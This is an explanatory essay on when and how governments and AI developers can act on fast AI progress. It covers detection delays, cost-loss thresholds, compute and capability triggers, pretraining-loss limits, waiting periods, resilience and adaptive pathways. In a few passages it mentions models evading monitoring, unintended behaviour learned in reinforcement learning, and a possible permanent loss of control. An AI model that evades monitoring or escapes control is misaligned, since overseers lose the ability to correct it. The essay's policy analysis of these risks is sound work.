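Reporting duties are useful only if governments or companies can still act on what they learn. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why they often can't. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this problem *Collingridge's dilemma*.

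One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, so it could hardly have made rules against smog or suburban sprawl. An unseen threshold makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because changing course can start to get harder before anyone has a reason to look.

The dilemma has exceptions. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and engines and refineries came to depend on it. Governments still got rid of it, though the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021. Doctors had warned about lead from the start, so early ignorance was only part of the problem. Collingridge advised preferring choices whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

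### Is there time to act?

A response comes in time only if this condition holds:

detection delay + decision delay < time left to act

The decision delay runs from the moment the evidence is available until a measure takes effect.

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that dated the company's faster progress from October 2025. Outsiders learned of the change about 13 months after it began. At double speed, Anthropic made as much progress in those 13 months as it would have made in 26 at its earlier pace. Any observer would have needed some of that time to tell a new trend from noise. But for much of it, Anthropic's staff could see scores that outsiders could not, and disclosure rules could shorten that part of the delay.

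OpenAI's pretraining loss is a more extreme case. Its trend bent in February 2026, nine months before publication, and Cotra and Denain estimate that progress after the bend was about seven times as fast as before. By that measure, outsiders were behind by more than five years of progress at the old rate.

If the danger lies at a certain level of capability, faster progress leaves less time to make rules before AI reaches it. Suppose that level was 48 months away at the old pace, and that a new law takes a year. Lawmakers would have had 36 months to start on the law, and faster progress shortens that time.

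| | Old pace continues | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the dangerous level | 48 months | 24 months |
| Detection delay | 13 months | 13 months |
| Decision delay | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time to spare | 23 months | 1 month too late |

A law would probably take longer than a year. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Governments can save most of this time by agreeing on a *trigger*, a condition that obliges someone to take a stated action once it is met. In the example, a response that took one month instead of twelve would leave ten months to spare.

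### How likely must a crossing be?

A council that has to decide whether to grit its roads does not wait until it is sure of ice. Meteorologists have a simple rule for such choices: act when

probability of the event > cost of acting / loss that acting would avoid

If gritting the roads costs a twentieth of the losses it would avoid in icy weather, the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 5 percent. The same rule applies to a threshold that nobody can confirm has been crossed. Someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 30 percent should support any measure that costs less than 30 percent of the loss it would avoid. This makes the dispute over whether Anthropic's pace rose 1.9-fold or twofold less important.

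The rule counts only the loss that the measure would prevent. If a safeguard fails half the time, the loss avoided falls from 20 to 10, and the chance of a crossing has to be above 10 percent to justify using it.

At a 5 percent threshold, 19 alarms in 20 can be false and the policy still breaks even, because 20 responses cost 20 and the one real case saves 20. But people lose patience. Suppose that after a false alarm only half the companies would respond to the next one, and that the next one has a 10 percent chance of being real. The false alarm then does further expected damage of 0.1 × 10, or 1, on top of the cost of responding. Acting is worthwhile only if

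20p > 1 + (1 − p) × 1

where p is the probability of a crossing. The threshold rises from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent.

One remedy is to begin with a check that takes little effort, as the US Air Force did when it was watching for a Soviet bomb test. A rule for AI could similarly require an outside inspection after a weak sign and a halt after a stronger one.

Measures that are hard to reverse need stronger evidence, because the losses they cause continue even if the alarm proves false. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a crossing, in which case acting would avoid a loss of 20, and evidence will settle the question within a year. A permanent measure causes a loss of 4, while a one-year pause causes a loss of 1. The table gives the net expected benefit of each choice.

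| Choice now | If next year is soon enough to prevent the harm | If next year is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent measure | −2 | −2 |
| Pause, then the permanent measure if the crossing is real | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wait, then the permanent measure if the crossing is real | 1.6 | 0 |

Waiting is best if the harm will still be preventable, and otherwise the pause is best. The permanent measure is worst in both cases, but it would be best if a crossing were much more likely.

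The rule is only as reliable as the estimates put into it. If someone sets the loss at 10,000 times the cost of acting, a 0.01 percent chance is enough to justify acting, and the rule would justify almost any measure. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection is strong against drastic measures, which depend on exact numbers, but weaker against inexpensive ones, which people can support even if their estimates differ tenfold.

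### Three kinds of trigger

Existing rules for AI use three main kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What it measures | How early it can work | How companies can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Before training starts | Train more efficiently, or use more computing power to run the model |
| Capability test with a safety margin | What a model can do in tests | After training, but below the dangerous level | Choose easy tests, or make little effort to bring out the model's full ability |
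| "Cannot rule out" | Whether the developer can show that a model is below the threshold | As soon as there is serious doubt | Accept weak evidence as enough to rule it out |

#### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This trigger is hard to argue about, and it gives the earliest warning of the three because a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts.

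A compute threshold weakens as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 needs only about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, well under the limit. Something like this may already have happened. On 4 December Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Faisal notes that outsiders had assumed much more. California's law sets its threshold at exactly 10²⁶ but also counts later stages of training, so it is unclear how many Claude models fall below it.

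The European Commission can partly correct for this by changing the threshold or by deciding that a model below it still poses a systemic risk. But these decisions take time, and the Commission first has to notice the model.

#### Capability tests

Some developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical skills to make biological weapons. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test for this. Novices simulate the main steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and researchers measure how much access raises the success rate.

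A test result always describes the recent past, so the trigger must be set below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 170 points on some index and models improve by 15 points a year. The company tests every three months and needs another two months to put safeguards in place. A model can gain 6.25 points in those five months, so the company should act at about 164.

If the pace has doubled without anyone noticing, a model that scores just under 164 in one test will be above 170 by the next, before the company has started on its safeguards. The margin therefore has to allow for the fastest plausible pace, and the observed pace is a poor guide to that when trend breaks take months to detect.

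#### "Cannot rule out"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections without having established that the model needed them. It could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a bioweapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic added filters against a narrow set of weapons-related requests and made the model's weights harder to steal.

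This was a sensible use of the cost rule, since the protections cost little compared with the possible harm and Anthropic could still sell the model. A developer would be much more reluctant to admit doubt if it then had to stop training. It can also accept weak evidence as proof that a model is safe, which was METR's complaint about the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A very strict developer, by contrast, can never rule out that a model has crossed the threshold once the tests become too easy, so the trigger applies to every model.

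Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies a lenient test of this kind to the cause of an acceleration, but not to its pace. If being unable to rule out a doubled pace had been enough to meet the threshold, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times would have met it.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a different trigger when he published the company's loss figures. He wants developers to agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

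*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be and thinks nobody may be testing for them yet. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.7 would take eight years at OpenAI's old rate of improvement, but only about 14 months at the new one.

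Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models have a lower loss per token. A common limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic's models first. Regulators could avoid this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure but thought the limit had three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not measure progress from reinforcement learning. He illustrated this with both companies' models, and Faisal reports the figures.

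| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that there is evidence that faulty ones contributed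 to some recent incidents.

A limit on pretraining loss would still let companies improve everything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially once a limit gives companies a reason to put all their effort into training after pretraining. On these figures, Kaplan is right that a limit on loss is incomplete, though it could still slow progress considerably.

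Kaplan would keep loss as one measurement and add three others: the model's capability score after all its training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. This covers more of what matters, but METR struggled to make the last measurement at Anthropic, where reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A limit based on it would be easy to dispute just when it was supposed to apply.

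#### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Researchers at the AI Futures Project support Pachocki's idea even in its simplest form, but Larsen and colleagues worry that companies could keep finding better training methods while they waited, without using them. Someone might steal those methods, and when the limit rose, a company could apply them all at once. If methods become three times as efficient each year, lifting a one-year limit would allow a threefold improvement in a single training run. If gw's account of the February 2026 bend is right, OpenAI's own curve already contains an example of stored progress arriving together.

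Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on loss would come too late. Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period avoids the detection problem because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone thinks a threshold is near. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps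 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Amodei chose a waiting period because recursive self-improvement has no natural starting point. Companies have used AI for years to make chips run faster and to filter data. At the far end of the same scale, an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement. The waiting period puts a rule somewhere in between without requiring anyone to say exactly when the process begins.

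Research continues during the wait because the company can keep using its previous model, so the effect depends on how much worse that model is. If models become twice as useful for research every year, a model that is 60 days behind is 11 percent less useful. If their usefulness doubles every three months, the same delay makes it about 37 percent less useful.

| Models become twice as useful | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 60-day wait |
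|---|---|---|
| Every year | 3% | 11% |
| Every three months | 10% | 37% |

A fixed wait slows AI development more when progress is faster, even if nobody has noticed the change of pace. This is the idea's main attraction, and it fits Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

#### How much time would it buy?

The AI Futures Project likes waiting periods but thinks these are too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates, which assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small.

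| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both sets of figures come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and both have wide uncertainty. But they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain in his first essay.

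A real waiting period might do less. The rule covers models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could release many small upgrades and argue that none of them qualified. It could also use more computing power to run the older model.

Lifland's group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap has a backlog problem too, since a company could switch its chips back to research when it ended. Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. The United States is not nearly that far ahead of China, so a long slowdown needs an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research now to make one more likely. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology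 first and believes that careful companies can make the risks very small. A government that accepts Amodei's view can reasonably start with short waits, while one that accepts Lifland's would regard them as practice for a much larger slowdown.

The statistician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. If six more generations of models remained before people lost control, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days, even if all work stopped during the waits.

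Developers approaching a threshold that nobody can see are like drivers in poor visibility. Slowing down makes a driver safer if they can then stop within the distance they can see. Similarly, a waiting period is most useful if developers use it to run tests that could detect the danger and are ready to act on a bad result. If they would carry on regardless, waiting only postpones the outcome. Stopping development avoids that problem, but if one company stops alone, the others are still developing.

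### Preparing without a trigger

Some defences do not require anyone to notice that a threshold has been crossed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to transform society, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how quickly this happens. In their view, making AI systems behave as intended is only one of many defences.

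Resilience means that society can absorb a shock and recover from it. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer whether an outage comes from an AI-assisted attack, a faulty update or a flood. Its managers can prepare for this without knowing how fast AI is improving. Much of this work remains to be done. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that critical infrastructure in the United States is coming to depend on AI for its core functions faster than operators can guard against the risks.

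Resilience also makes triggers easier to use. If better preparation halves the loss from a crossing, from 20 units to 10, an emergency measure that costs 1 unit becomes worthwhile only once the probability of a crossing reaches 10 percent, instead of 5. Governments can then wait for better evidence and will raise fewer false alarms.

Resilience has two limits. It also takes time to prepare, and a hospital can't train its staff to work on paper after the computers have failed. More importantly, resilience helps people recover, which is impossible after a point of no return. It works well against cyberattacks and lost jobs but less well against a permanent loss of control, for which society still needs some way to slow or stop development beforehand. Kapoor and colleagues leave room for this by asking for a range of defences, though they would put much more of the effort into resilience than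 AI companies now do.

### Adaptive pathways

Engineers who plan flood defences can combine early preparation with triggers. They do not know how fast the sea will rise, and a barrier takes decades to plan and build. In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, in which planners work out when each measure will stop being enough and what could replace it. They then choose signs to monitor and set a trigger early enough to leave time to build the replacement. The plan for London's Thames estuary is similar. England's Environment Agency updated it in 2023 and moved the deadline for raising some of the river defences from 2065 to 2050.

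A pathway for AI research could use the acceleration factor, which is the current pace of progress divided by an earlier pace. Suppose a government wants people to be able to check each generation of AI research before the next begins. In this invented example, reports and inspections are enough up to a factor of 2, and a 60-day waiting period is enough up to 3. Above 3, only a cap on computing power for research is enough. The factor rises by 0.1 a month, and each measurement is three months old when the government receives it.

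trigger = level at which the old measure fails − monthly rise × (detection delay + time to prepare)

| Next measure | Needed when the factor reaches | Time to prepare | Start preparing when the measured factor is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day waiting period | 2 | 2 months | 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Cap on computing power | 3 | 9 months | 3 − 0.1 × 12 = 1.8 |

The government has to start work on the cap at 1.8, before the waiting period is necessary, because the cap takes longer to prepare. It can drop the preparations if later measurements fall, or go straight to the cap if companies find ways round the waiting period. On these figures, METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would already have triggered preparations for both, without anyone having to settle whether the true value was 2.

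This is close to what Collingridge recommended, since every step is small and the government can correct it. But the approach can fail if the factor rises faster. At 0.2 a month instead of 0.1, the triggers drop to 1.0 and 0.6. A factor of 1.0 means progress has not accelerated, so the government would have had to start work on the cap before there was any speed-up to measure.
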